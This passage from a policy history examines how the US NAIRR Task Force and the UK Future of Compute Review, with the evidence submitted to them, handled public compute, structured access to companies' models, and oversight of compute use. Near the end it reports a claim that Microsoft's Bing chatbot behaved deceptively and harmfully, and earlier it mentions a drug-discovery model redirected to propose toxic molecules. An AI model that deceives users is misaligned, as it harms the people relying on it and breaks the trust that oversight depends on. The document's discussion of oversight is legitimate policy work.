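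Heim and Anderljung nevertheless asked the panel, as an open question, whether compute was the right form of help. Researchers given money instead could choose between staff, data and machines, and might choose better than a central planner. In favour of compute, they noted that university purchasing rules can hinder purchases, and that academics left to themselves may prefer theoretical questions to building large systems. A national fund could also bargain for lower prices from cloud companies.

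Heim and Anderljung argued for structured access because of the risk of misuse. Scientists had told an AI drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it proposed several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A provider that keeps such a model behind an API can block dangerous results and monitor what users ask for, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights. They wanted the government to encourage providers in the UK to offer some powerful models through APIs, and wanted any public compute fund to have the equipment to host them.

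The third of Heim and Anderljung's five recommendations asked for people outside AI laboratories to "scrutinise and understand" the models that used the most compute or had the greatest effect on people. They argued that as these systems take more important decisions, society has a greater need to know how they fail and why they behave as they do, but the compute divide leaves fewer outside experts able to find out. They proposed that a British fund run an API for models from companies, academics and government bodies. Their examples were a system that officials use to identify suspected tax fraud and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which researchers could test for a tendency to increase polarisation. Neither has to be a large model. Heim and Anderljung wanted scrutiny to depend on a system's influence as well as its size, which brought them closer to AI Now's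 concerns than their interest in compute might suggest.

They made two further recommendations, on the conditions for receiving public compute and on working with allies to secure the supply of chips. They also disclosed that Anderljung, though writing for GovAI, was on a part-time secondment to a Cabinet Office unit that dealt with opportunities from Brexit.

### Governing the use of compute

The other notable British submission is *Future of compute review - submission of evidence* (2022), held in Cambridge University's repository. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wrote it with Cambridge researchers Shahar Avin and Katherine Collins and Anthropic employees Jack Clark and Jared Mueller. The proposed rules might have applied to Anthropic, so its employees had an interest in the outcome, but they also knew how AI companies use compute.

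Their first recommendation was more compute for academics, especially those working on beneficial applications and on AI safety and security. They argued that whoever has large-scale compute decides what AI developers try to achieve, and that academics with more of it would examine commercial research more closely and shift incentives toward long-term benefits for society. They also suggested access to trained models through APIs, so both British submissions asked for more compute and for model access.

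In their second recommendation, Whittlestone and colleagues asked the panel to consider how the government could monitor and govern the use of compute across AI development, not just in research. Officials lacked both information about possible harms and tools to prevent them, and overseeing compute could help with both. Compute is easier to measure than data, algorithms or talent, and a few organisations supply and use most of it. Whittlestone and colleagues proposed tiers of oversight that became stricter as the amount of compute increased, and presented this as compatible with the government's wish for regulation that favours innovation.

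GovAI also proposed tiers, but as a condition of receiving public compute. Heim and Anderljung told the American Task Force that its interim report dealt well with protecting sensitive data but too little with the dangers of models people might build on the NAIRR. Under their scheme, a small project would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept occasional checks. A very large one would follow the risk management framework that NIST was preparing and undergo a longer review. It might also have to accept outside audits, or first open its model to a few dozen researchers and pay those who found flaws.

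They suggested setting the thresholds as a fraction of the arithmetic operations used in the final training run of the best existing models. They conceded that the limits would have to vary by field, because the leading protein-folding models need far less compute than the leading language models. A threshold based on compute alone could also miss a specialised model that is dangerous without being large, as the drug-discovery example shows. They accepted that projects in high-risk fields such as health care might need stricter rules whatever their size.

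Supporters and opponents of the research cloud came close to agreeing on conditions for its users. Anthropic suggested that researchers assess the wider effects of their work and that the few largest projects face a more demanding review. If the NAIRR went ahead, AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted at least a social impact statement from every applicant and independent reviewers with enough resources to monitor how people used it.

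### Compute, access and rules

The submissions contain three requests that a panel could grant or refuse separately: compute to build rival models, access to examine existing ones, and rules on who may use large amounts of compute.

Compute for rival models would have cost by far the most, but a government could buy it without asking any AI developer to open a model. This request was also the most open to the criticism that it would enrich the large technology companies, which would rent out much of the hardware.

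Access to existing models would have cost little and required the companies' consent. A panel that wanted academics or officials to examine GPT-3 itself had to recommend some form of access, whatever else it proposed. Because chemists also want GPUs, a firm proposal for access is much better evidence that a panel was interested in scrutiny than a large order of GPUs.

The proposed rules on the use of compute differed in whom they would bind. GovAI's tiers applied to people who accepted public compute, so university teams would have faced the heaviest reviews, while a company training a larger model on its own machines would have faced none. Whittlestone and colleagues addressed AI development as a whole, including companies. The government would then have had to regulate private computing, a much bigger step than allocating time on public machines.

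## The US Task Force reports of May 2022 and January 2023

The NAIRR Task Force proposed a large amount of compute for academics and strict rules for its users, but no way for academics to examine the models that companies had built. Its members voted on a first version of the plan, *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022), on 20 May 2022. It set out a vision and preliminary recommendations. In January 2023 they approved the final plan, which added a budget, a timetable and a draft bill for Congress.

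The interim report pleased Stanford HAI, which had started the campaign for a research cloud. In *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the institute wrote that a large majority of the report's recommendations closely matched its own 2021 blueprint.

### A federation with an outside operator

The Task Force wanted a federation of separately run resources that would work together under common rules, rather than a single supercomputer. University computing centres, national laboratories and commercial cloud companies would supply the compute. Other providers would supply data sets, software, training materials and testbeds for trying out AI systems. A researcher would sign in once on a web portal, choose a machine and a data set from a catalogue, start a job and see how much of their allowance remained.

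The NAIRR Task Force proposed that an organisation outside government, which it called the Operating Entity, run the system from day to day. This could be a university, a laboratory, a company or a consortium. The operator would build the portal, write the rules for users and handle applications, but other organisations would own and run most of the hardware. The NSF would pay the operator and supervise it through an office of eight to ten officials, some on loan from other agencies.

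A Steering Committee of senior officials from the agencies with large stakes in AI research would set strategy. The head of the White House's National AI Initiative Office would chair it. Congress would give each agency money for its own contribution, so one might pay for a supercomputer and another for medical data. Four advisory bodies, for science, technology, ethics and users, would meet at least twice a year.

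The Task Force took this division of labour from a 1999 study of the country's synchrotrons, neutron sources and high-field magnets. At those facilities, one agency looks after the core of the machine and others pay for the experimental stations around it. Visiting scientists from many fields bring their own samples and questions.

The operator would divide the system into two security zones. NAIRR-Open would follow open-science practices, with easy sign-on and rules light enough for a classroom. NAIRR-Secure would consist of closed environments for legally protected information, such as health records and confidential government data. A specialised provider would run and monitor NAIRR-Secure and control what left it. Both zones would follow the Five Safes, a British framework under which a resource's managers check projects, people, data, settings and outputs.

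### What the money would buy

The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion, or $375 million a year, would go to resources, $370 million to the operator and $30 million to outside evaluation. These items add up to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force rounded down. Every two years the agencies would spend $750 million on a new round of resources with a life of six years, so that about a third of the system would always be recent. No provider could receive more than $200 million, enough on the Task Force's assumptions to buy a machine for $90 million and run it with the other $110 million.

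The Task Force started its estimate with the number of researchers. It took what one unnamed agency had spent on advanced computing between fiscal years 2016 and 2021, and adjusted the sum because demand had exceeded supply. Meeting the demand would have cost more than $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53,000 each. The Task Force then allowed for growth in the AI community and added money for data, software and training. It assumed that the average NAIRR user would need about as much compute as a typical user of existing research machines. The budget is therefore based on ordinary scientific computing, and it has no separate line for building or examining frontier models.

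In its recommendations on hardware, the Task Force distinguished capacity, the ability to serve many users, from capability, the ability to train the most demanding models. For capability, it said the NAIRR should include at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters. The operator could buy this machine or use an existing one. The Task Force preferred that it be ready when the NAIRR opened to users, no more than 21 months after the programme started.

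A box in the final report shows where that ambition came from. It lists GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a 2021 Google model with 1.6 trillion, and a slightly larger one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model with a cost figure in the box has only 1.5 billion parameters and cost about $1.6 million, so the Task Force published no estimate for training a model of the size it wanted the NAIRR to handle.

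The Task Force set an opening capacity target for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) of 48 to 60 million hours on machines with four GPUs each. That would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems as large as GPT-3. At full size, the NAIRR would have three times the capacity, enough for 150,000 people, or for 75,000 people and up to 120 such teams.

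The Task Force used the 40 teams to illustrate scale. It reserved no time for them and did not say whether they would build new models, repeat a company's work or do something else. But it did plan for academics to work at the scale of GPT-3, which was Anthropic's condition for replicating and criticising industry's systems. The Task Force asked for less in the draft bill, which would require the NAIRR to offer "not less than 1 large-scale machine-learning supercomputer" but did not specify the size of model it should train.

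### Trustworthy AI as a goal

The NAIRR's stated objective was to "strengthen and democratize the U.S. AI innovation ecosystem" while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Under it the Task Force set four goals:

1. Spur innovation.
2. Increase the diversity of talent.
3. Improve capacity.
4. Advance trustworthy AI.

The fourth goal and other passages give some support to the view that public compute was for scrutiny. The executive summary and conclusion both list "AI auditing, testing and evaluation" and AI safety among the critical areas in which the NAIRR could open up progress. The Task Force wanted better testing and auditing methods to help manage AI's risks. Its glossary includes work on the safety, reliability and interpretability of AI systems in AI research, so a safety researcher would have been an ordinary user of the NAIRR. The Task Force also said that scientific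 and advocacy groups, including those concerned with civil rights, should be able to use it for "research and evaluation that promote the responsible development and use of AI".

Under one provision, the operator should archive any data set it withdrew because of legal or ethical problems. Researchers could then study how different biases arise in data and how well AI models handle such data. The archive would be useful for finding faults in models, though researchers would still have to supply the models themselves.

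The proposals in all of these passages would allow people to scrutinise large models, but the Task Force gave that work no priority over protein folding or crop forecasting. The executive summary gives auditing and safety as examples of the progress that would follow "across all scientific fields and disciplines" once more people had access.

Outside inspection plays only a small part in the Task Force's account of how AI becomes trustworthy. It held that a narrow group of people, at large companies and rich universities, does most of the advanced research, and that their narrow range of ideas contributes to biased systems. It concluded that giving more kinds of people the means to do research should produce better AI. Announcing the interim report, Parker, then a co-chair, wrote that "it matters who is doing the AI research and development". Manish Parashar, the other co-chair, argued in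 NSF's *Bridging the resource divide for artificial intelligence research* that a wider range of people would shape the best innovations.

The argument is about the AI that newcomers would build, and it may well be right. It applies less to the systems that companies already sell. A researcher at a small college might use the NAIRR to design a fairer hiring program, but would learn little from it about the program that a local employer had bought.

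The measures of success that the Task Force suggested for the outside evaluator have the same emphasis. The innovation measures include start-ups, patents and the growth of firms connected with NAIRR users. The eight measures for trustworthy AI are mostly counts of academic output and activity: tools that users develop, papers on AI ethics that cite the NAIRR, the share of all AI publications that deal with ethics, and use of and spending on the ethics training. No measure counts the models that users tested, the faults they found or the changes that a developer made as a result.

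These were only examples, and the evaluator could have added others. But the Task Force asked the operator to report the percentage of machine time used for environmental research, and did not ask for the same figure for safety or evaluation.

The White House announced the plan as a way to broaden access to the resources that AI research needs, and the officials it quoted spoke of innovation and American competitiveness. They mentioned preventing harm to people's rights only when describing other projects, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that the administration had published in October 2022. The Computing Research Association's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), a summary for its members in academic and industrial computing, condenses the plan into eight points, none of which is outside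 testing of companies' models.

### Who would get time, and how quickly

Most users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities and colleges. Staff of non-profit organisations, federal agencies and laboratories, and state, local and tribal governments could also apply, as could small firms with federal research grants. Larger companies could have limited time for research in the public interest. The Task Force wanted academic users to have priority, especially those at institutions with little equipment of their own.

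The list covers nearly everyone who might test a company's model, including professors who audit algorithms, civil liberties groups and NIST officials. A commercial auditing firm would have had more trouble getting access. Without a small-business grant, it would have needed to show a public interest or buy computing time, if any was for sale. The Task Force based eligibility on where testers worked and created no category for testing itself.

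Users would receive credits to spend on computer time, data or other services. Each federal agency would have a quota of credits to distribute with its research grants or through its own process. Other applicants would apply to the operator. Those with small projects, worth about $1,000, would fill in a short form and get an answer in less than two weeks. Expert panels would review larger proposals four times a year, and the operator would cap the size and length of these proposals.

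Quarterly review is fast enough for a three-year research programme but too slow for a tester who learns in March that a company will release a model in April. Two other provisions would have suited such a tester better. One would have given the operator's director a reserve of 5 to 10% of all resources for urgent or unusual needs. The Task Force was thinking of the research that began when COVID-19 appeared, but its wording would not have prevented a director from using the reserve for a pre-release test.

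The agency quotas were the other possibility. The Task Force gave agencies latitude in how they made awards, so NIST could have spent its credits on evaluating AI systems. Both routes required an official to choose this use, and the Task Force did not suggest it.

### Testbeds

Testbeds sound more like a facility for examining AI than any other part of the plan. The NAIRR Task Force divided them into two kinds in its interim report. A comparison testbed shows which of several methods works best on a common problem. A validation testbed helps a developer decide whether a complete system is ready for the next stage of development.

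Comparison testbeds take four forms. In the simplest, researchers train on a public data set and measure the result on an agreed test set, as with ImageNet. In the second, the organiser hides the test data so that nobody can tune a model to it, as in many contests on the website Kaggle. In the third, researchers test complete systems in a simulated world. In the fourth, they test them in the real world, as the US military research agency DARPA did with its races for driverless vehicles.

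The Task Force's reason for wanting standard competitions comes close to an argument for scrutiny. It observed that AI researchers had often evaluated their systems on private data, which made their claims hard for others to check or repeat. Standard competitions would make such claims easier to test. But entry is voluntary, people usually enter with a method they are proud of, and a company that feared the result could stay away.

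Someone checking a company's finished product would more likely want a validation testbed. In its interim report, the Task Force recommended that these testbeds "should not be the focus of the NAIRR", because they matter more for turning AI into products, and said that NIST or industry groups were better placed to run them. The final report softened this position slightly, allowing the NAIRR to support validation testbeds for early-stage research and for moving research into use, but not for the purpose of validating commercial products.

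This sentence is the most direct evidence in either report. Elsewhere the Task Force leaves out companies' models, which could be an oversight. Here it considered using the NAIRR's facilities to check commercial products and ruled it out, at least for this kind of testbed. But the Task Force objected to the NAIRR doing the work of product development, and the exclusion would not have stopped an academic from using ordinary NAIRR time to measure bias in a commercial model.

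Some of the testbeds the Task Force had in mind examined companies' products. Its list of existing testbeds that might help NAIRR users includes NIST's Facial Recognition Vendor Test, which measures the accuracy of face-recognition software that developers submit. The NAIRR operator would have listed such testbeds in a catalogue and helped researchers connect to them, but NIST would still have decided what to test.

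### Access to companies' models

Neither the final report nor its draft bill contains a clause that gives researchers access to a company's model. The closest passage, on partnerships, would let companies contribute "tools, data, models, computational resources" in exchange for access to NAIRR resources. The company would choose which model to offer and on what terms. It might contribute an older model it no longer needed to protect, or one it wanted academics to build on.

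The Task Force also proposed an "AI data commons", a shared library in which users would publish data, code and models for others to use. Downloading from it would use no credits. The commons would have made it easier to study models whose makers were willing to release the weights, and those makers would mainly have been academics.

The interim report included something closer to structured access. It described three levels of software. Experts would assemble their own virtual machines, most researchers would use standard packages, and beginners would use APIs to send requests to ready-made services, such as language processing, run by the NAIRR or affiliated organisations. A large language model behind an API would have fitted that description, but the Task Force wanted the services for convenience and did not mention examining them. The final report dropped the three levels and discussed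 open-source software packages instead.

GovAI asked for an API platform for large models in June 2022, and the Task Force listed GovAI among the groups that responded to the interim report. The Task Force did not adopt the proposal in its final report or explain why. It may have preferred to leave such details to the operator, which would have been free to sign contracts and partnerships with outside organisations and could have negotiated access with OpenAI. Researchers might have paid for that access with their credits, since the Task Force let them spend credits on unspecified "other services". Even the smallest allocation would have more than covered the study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 that GovAI had priced at under $100.

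NAIRR-Secure's controls on what could leave it might have eased companies' fear that someone would copy their model weights. But the Task Force designed the zone to protect personal and government data. It planned for data owners to control access to their data and did not address model owners. Hosting a frontier model there would have required new agreements, and probably stronger protection against theft than health records need.

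### Rules for users and the use of findings

The Task Force was much more thorough about the conduct of the NAIRR's users. All users would complete annual training in privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The Ethics Advisory Board would help write the criteria for judging proposals, drawing on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's forthcoming risk management framework. The draft bill went further and would have required a process for auditing research done on the NAIRR, covering the safety and trustworthiness of "artificial intelligence systems developed using Resources of the NAIRR".

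The Task Force proposed audits only for AI models built with public compute. A university team that trained a language model on the NAIRR would have faced an ethics review and possibly an audit. A company using its own machines would have faced neither, as under GovAI's proposed rules. Under the draft bill, applications for more valuable resources would receive more scrutiny.

The Task Force had expert advice on auditing. Its December 2021 session on privacy and civil rights requirements included Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation, who studies audits of algorithms, and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, one of the two institutes that had urged the Task Force to reject the whole project. In April 2022 a second group of experts, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, discussed review processes for the NAIRR. In both sessions the Task Force took its questions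 from its charge from Congress.

GovAI had also wanted stricter conditions for larger projects, and the Task Force partly agreed. Under its plan, "the bar for review increases" with the size of the request. Applicants with large proposals would have to describe the work, its funding and the compute it needed, while those with small ones would need little more than proof of eligibility. This information would let reviewers judge whether a project was a good use of public money, but not what harm the finished model might do. The Task Force left that question to the ethics criteria, which the operator had yet to write.

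The draft bill would have required a public list of NAIRR projects, updated at least every three months, with the researchers' names, questions, methods and expected results. The list would have given a company advance notice of any study of its model. Users would also have had to make their publications, data and code public as far as possible, which would have helped outsiders check academic work and made any criticism of a company's model public.

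If a user had published a paper showing that a commercial model gave dangerous medical advice, no official would have had a duty to read it, pass it to a regulator or ask the company for a reply. Any response would have been up to the paper's readers. The draft bill would let staff, users and members of the public report violations of scientific integrity, anonymously if they wished, but only violations by people connected with the NAIRR. The Steering Committee's annual report would cover the NAIRR's own progress.

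### From the interim report to the final one

| Matter | Interim report, May 2022 | Final report, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No estimate | $2.6 billion over six years |
| Lead agency | None; several agencies share the funding | NSF, with other agencies paying for resources |
| Oversight | Board of governors from agencies, universities and companies | Steering Committee of federal officials |
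| Sensitive data | Only if someone later decides to include them | A separate zone, NAIRR-Secure |
| Large models | Capability for "the largest research problems in AI" | A machine for trillion-parameter models |
| Validation testbeds | Mainly for NIST and industry | Allowed for early research, but not to validate commercial products |
| Research on trustworthiness | Resources specifically set aside | A goal, with no reserved share |

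The change in the last row matters most for scrutiny. In the interim report, the Task Force wanted NAIRR resources "specifically allocated to support research on AI trustworthiness", which would have given such work priority over other fields for machine time. The final report has no equivalent. The Task Force did not explain the omission and may have believed that the fourth goal covered the point.

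Other changes pull in the opposite direction. The trillion-parameter machine would have made it easier to replicate companies' models, and the secure zone would have let researchers test AI systems on real medical or official records. Removing the board of governors put federal officials in sole charge of strategy. The NAIRR Task Force explained the removal in an endnote, saying that a board and a Steering Committee might issue conflicting instructions. As a side effect, a later administration could have directed the NAIRR toward testing companies' models without first persuading a board on which industry had seats.

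In May 2022 the Task Force warned that a single managing agency might bend the NAIRR to its own mission. By January 2023 it had settled on a compromise in which one agency would house the NAIRR without controlling its strategy. It chose NSF as that agency "by majority opinion", which implies that at least one member disagreed. The Task Force did not record how many members disagreed or what alternative they preferred.

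The Task Force published its criteria for choosing an agency, which included ties to the AI research community, experience of supporting research, a role in workforce training, and a commitment to equity. By those standards NSF, which funds university science, was the natural choice. A panel that saw the NAIRR as a place to test AI systems might have asked for experience in measurement and evaluation, which would have favoured NIST. There is no sign that the disagreement was about whether the NAIRR should be used for testing.

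Even less is known about the final vote. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* reported that a majority approved the plan at the meeting of 13 January 2023, but it gave no count and did not name anyone who voted against it. The result could have been narrow or nearly unanimous.

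## The UK review of March 2023 and the first response to it

Zoubin Ghahramani's panel published the British plan seven weeks after the US Task Force approved its own. The panel's ten recommendations cover machines, skills, energy use and coordination. None deals with examining a company's model, though the panel raised AI oversight in a few sentences of its third and fourth chapters. Five researchers, one of them at OpenAI, then complained that the panel had done too little with the subject.

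The UK government released the review on 6 March 2023 as part of the launch of the Science and Technology Framework, a wider plan for British research, according to techUK's *Future of Compute Review report published* (2023). techUK is a trade association whose director Sue Daley sat on the review panel. Rishi Sunak had launched the inquiry as Chancellor and was Prime Minister by the time it reported. A banner on the government's page for the review wrongly attributes it to the Johnson government of 2019 to 2022. The page dates from June 2022, when Boris Johnson was in office, and the label probably stayed when officials added the finished report. Ghahramani addressed his covering letter to Jeremy Hunt, Sunak's Chancellor, and to Michelle Donelan, who ran the science and technology department that Sunak had created a month earlier.

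### The case for spending

Ghahramani compared large-scale compute to electricity and the railways, as infrastructure on which the rest of the economy depends. The panel believed that more compute would bring growth and scientific discoveries, and that Britain was losing ground. In 2005 Britain was level with Japan, behind only the United States. By November 2022 it ranked tenth and had 1.3% of the world's capacity. Its best public machine, ARCHER2, ranked 28th in the world, and the American machine Frontier was 56 times as powerful. The panel did not expect private investors to close the gap, because the machines are expensive and the technology is risky.

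It backed this argument with estimates of economic return. For example, one research council's £466 million of spending on supercomputing would bring the country between £3 billion and £9.1 billion in benefits. That estimate includes the effect of research on national output, the gains to industry and the value of training people. The panel did not try to estimate the value of independent knowledge of what AI systems do, which would be hard to put a figure on.

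The case studies show that the panel had many kinds of user in mind. Unilever simulated the skin's natural defences, Rolls-Royce wanted to model a complete jet engine, and a farming technology firm used video of cattle to work out when farmers should sell them. Government scientists searched for old drainage ditches in peat bogs. The public-sector users the panel lists include the Met Office, the Ministry of Defence and the health service, but no regulator that tests AI systems.

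One case study does involve checking other people's software. ORCHA, a small company, evaluates health apps so that doctors can recommend good ones. Data scientists at the Hartree Centre, a public facility that helps businesses use compute, helped ORCHA automate some of its data collection and sort apps by quality. The Centre was thus helping an outside evaluator assess commercial products, although these were much simpler than a large AI model. The panel presented the project as a way to improve a small firm's data skills.

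### The ten recommendations

The panel asked the government to do the following.

1. Publish a ten-year vision for compute in 2023 and a detailed roadmap by spring 2024.
2. Set up a national body to coordinate public compute.
3. Give all users the hardware, software, skills and data they need, and encourage new users, especially small firms.
4. Build an exascale machine by 2026, starting with a smaller first phase at once.
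5. Make it easier to move work between public machines and commercial clouds, and buy cloud services on better terms.
6. Increase compute for AI research immediately, by setting up a UK AI Research Resource by summer 2023 and putting accelerators in future facilities.
7. Limit the environmental cost of compute.
8. Train and keep skilled people.
9. Provide guidance on security.
10. Work with other countries.

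An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. Frontier had cost about $600 million, and the panel noted that the government had set aside no money for a British equivalent. The panel proposed a first phase with a quarter of the final capacity, so that researchers could adapt their software before the full machine arrived. This phase alone would have more than ten times the power of ARCHER2. Both phases would serve science and business in general and include accelerators for AI.

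The UK AI Research Resource would be reserved for AI. It would have at least 3,000 of the best accelerators, about three times the number then available to British researchers, along with data sets and skilled staff. The panel based the figure on existing supply, competitors' spending, and the needs of both individual researchers and large training runs. It wanted to go beyond BLOOM and GLM-130B, a language model that Chinese academics and a start-up had trained on 768 A100s for more than two months. The panel did not estimate the cost. Because the machines would take time to buy and install, it suggested renting cloud capacity in the meantime.

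The panel proposed that any AI researcher in the country could use a modest amount of compute for experiments. Larger projects would compete in frequent calls open to "any UK entity", including companies. A British commercial auditing firm could therefore have applied, whereas the US Task Force would have admitted such a firm only under special conditions. But the panel wanted the calls to favour a mixture of research and commercial projects that would "spark innovation", so an auditor would have had to compete on those terms.

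The press treated the review as an infrastructure plan. Computer Weekly reported the panel's warning that Britain would struggle to become a technology superpower without a national compute strategy. Tech Monitor highlighted the investment in AI research and the exascale machine, which it misdated to 2030.

### Independence and influence

The review first mentions oversight in chapter 3, where the panel described how AI researchers cope with the shortage of accelerators. Some depend on partners in industry or abroad, "leading to a loss of research independence". The panel added that this has "implications for oversight and safety", but moved on to start-ups in the next sentence without saying what they are. It may have meant that researchers who get their accelerators from a company will hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. But the remark also covers foreign partners, and a German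 supercomputing centre, for example, has no AI product to protect. The panel may therefore have been thinking more broadly of researchers who cannot choose their own subjects, as it mentioned work with little commercial promise in the same sentence as oversight and safety.

Chapter 4 returns to help from industry. Some public researchers had free use of Nvidia's Cambridge-1 supercomputer, and others worked with leading private laboratories. The panel objected that such access was "ad hoc, preferential" and that nobody could rely on it in the long term. This objection was about supply, so a company could have met it by promising every professor free accelerators for ten years, even though the professors would have remained just as dependent on industry.

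The panel also suggested that the government explore a partnership with industry to deliver AI compute quickly. If a public body decided who received computing time, the company that owned the hardware would have had little say over what researchers studied, but the panel did not discuss this safeguard.

The panel also observed in chapter 3 that AI researchers need to "interrogate the underlying data" to learn how a training set affects a model's behaviour. This is one of the more thorough ways to study a model, but it requires access to the data. The panel was referring to open data sets, many of them built by independent researchers with donated money. It did not ask companies to reveal theirs.

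In chapter 4 the panel made a larger claim, that without enough compute Britain "lacks the agency to steer the development of frontier AI" in line with its values. It did not explain how owning accelerators would let a country steer companies based elsewhere. A government might gain influence by testing foreign models and publishing the results, or by building its own model as an example. After making the claim, the panel called for investment and described a plan to build such a model.

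### The Turing Foundation Model

The plan came from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute proposed to lead research on building large language models, with government bodies and private companies as partners, because only a handful of companies, most of them foreign, could afford to develop such models. It called the project the Turing Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. According to the panel, the project would give the public sector an AI system it could trust, train hundreds of PhD students and lead to new companies.

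The AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo from December of that year, shows why the idea appealed to people close to government. The Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers, warned that Britain risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies". It foresaw language models helping doctors and teachers, and hostile states using them for disinformation and cyberattacks. Drawing on the institute's discussions with possible partners, it also listed what the programme would need: a large compute resource, research on how to build the models, training for new specialists, and ways to involve start-ups.

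Four months after the review, the project was still undecided, and *A sovereign AI capability for the UK* (Girolami and Wooldridge, 2023) described three options for it. Mark Girolami was the institute's chief scientist, and Michael Wooldridge, whom the panel had thanked for his help, directed its AI programme.

- Britain could build its own equivalent of ChatGPT. This would take about 100 highly paid specialists and at least 18 months, probably much longer, and would cost more than the £100 million that the government had by then given a new taskforce on foundation models. The project might fail or produce a model well behind the best.
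- Britain could have trusted companies build models with their own software, using British data on secure British machines. The country would not own the program code but would have some say in the design. This could probably be done for £100 million.
- Britain could license finished products. This carried the least risk, but Girolami and Wooldridge doubted that it would count as a sovereign capability at all.

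Girolami and Wooldridge also complained that most companies controlled all access to their systems and did not open their code or data to inspection, which limited what universities could study. A home-built model would have solved this problem, but only for that model. Researchers could have traced its faults back to the data and published what they found, but they would have learned little about the newest dangers if it lagged well behind GPT-4. The second option might have taught them more about the companies' methods, because they would have worked beside company engineers during training. But the companies would have set the terms, and Girolami and Wooldridge expected the negotiations to be the hardest part.

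Cosine, a private technology company, later took up the idea. IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) reports that the company plans to train a frontier model entirely on a public supercomputer, with the Turing Institute among its partners.

### Companies' models and safety oversight

The review panel wanted public AI systems to include a platform on which companies could let "select users" work with their models, "securely shared through structured access". This was the part of the review most directly relevant to scrutiny. The US Task Force had not proposed anything similar, although GovAI had asked both governments for it.

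The panel did not say who the selected users would be or what they would do with the models. They might have been academics looking for dangerous abilities, or hospitals and small firms that wanted to use a good model without sending their data abroad. The word "securely" suggests that the panel was thinking of the companies' need to protect their weights. The panel gave no reason why a company would take part, and did not propose paying or obliging any to do so. Still, safety researchers could have joined a platform built for hospitals, and the panel wrote that public systems "should" provide the platform, which is firmer than anything it wrote about oversight.

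A few paragraphs later, the review said that AI research was becoming more "dual-use", able to serve both helpful and harmful ends, and so the government "may wish to consider" how this research undergoes ethics and safety oversight. This probably meant research on public machines, since the panel had just described how to allocate time on them. If so, the oversight would have covered only the users of public compute, as in the American plan.

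The rest of the panel's paragraph could apply to companies. The panel suggested that the government "could" use its spending on compute to support two existing policies. One was a plan by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to encourage a market in AI assurance (independent checks on whether an AI system works as claimed). The other was the approach to regulation that the Office for AI, a policy unit, was developing. The support "could include" research into technical ways to monitor and verify how much compute people use to train and run advanced systems.

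A regulator might use such techniques to detect an undeclared training run or check a company's account of a declared one. The panel came close to the 2022 proposal by Whittlestone and her co-authors that the government monitor compute use across the whole industry. But it suggested only funding research on the tools, and did not say who would use them or under what law.

### What reached the recommendations

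Throughout the review, the panel summed up its arguments in short boxes headed "Action required", which became the final recommendations with few changes. The box on AI compute comes directly after the paragraph on risk. In it, the panel asked for accelerators, data sets and staff, but left out oversight and the platform for companies' models, both of which it had raised a few lines earlier.

| Passage in chapters 3 and 4 | What remains in the ten recommendations |
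|---|---|
| Dependence on partners costs researchers independence and affects oversight and safety | Recommendation 6 would supply independent compute, but gives competitiveness as the reason |
| Researchers need to examine training data | Recommendation 6 includes "key datasets", for general use |
| Britain cannot steer frontier AI in line with its values | Recommendation 6 refers to becoming an AI superpower and recommendation 10 to international influence |
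| Turing Foundation Model | Not named, though recommendation 6 allows for large training runs |
| Platform for structured access to private models | Nothing |
| Ethics and safety oversight of dual-use research | Nothing |
| Support for AI assurance and regulation | Nothing |
| Research on monitoring compute use | Nothing |

The recommendations use some of the vocabulary of oversight, but with a different meaning. Under recommendation 2, the new national body would "measure and monitor UK compute" by surveying users, so that the government could match supply to demand. The "risk-based approach" in recommendation 9 deals with security breaches at computing facilities. The panel wanted to stop intruders from stealing data, and did not address what an authorised user might build.

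Lack of space does not explain the omissions. The panel's recommendations covered accounting rules for cloud services and the management of cooling water, and a sentence asking the UK AI Research Resource to host companies' models would have taken no more space than either. The panel also described its recommendations as a complete package and warned against carrying out only parts of it.

Officials could still have acted on the earlier chapters. But the recommendation for the UK AI Research Resource included a size, a purpose and a deadline, so anyone could check whether the government had delivered it. The platform had none of these, so a minister could have ignored it without having to explain why.

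### The joint response

*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* called the review a missed opportunity. The paper was by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. All except Sastry had worked on the evidence submitted in 2022.

If OpenAI itself endorsed the response, it was asking for rules on its own work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced the response as a joint publication of the four organisations, but GovAI's page for it has a disclaimer that the views belong to the authors and not to GovAI. It is therefore safer to read the response as the opinion of five individuals, Whittlestone and colleagues. They did quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently written that major governments should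 have insight into the largest training runs.

The five welcomed the UK AI Research Resource but complained that the panel had not addressed how to make sure people use compute responsibly, especially when developing frontier models. The panel had admitted that AI applications needing a great deal of compute bring "novel risks", but only in a short paragraph with no practical recommendation.

They were right about the recommendations but a little unfair to the paragraph, which did propose research on monitoring. They also did not mention the sentence on structured access.

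Whittlestone and colleagues argued that models trained with a great deal of compute develop abilities that are hard to predict. They cited Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as a recent public example, describing its behaviour as deceptive and harmful. As in the evidence of 2022, they argued that governments could oversee compute more easily than data or algorithms, and they added that compute is hard to copy. A government could therefore watch the few largest projects and leave other AI work alone. They offered four ideas.

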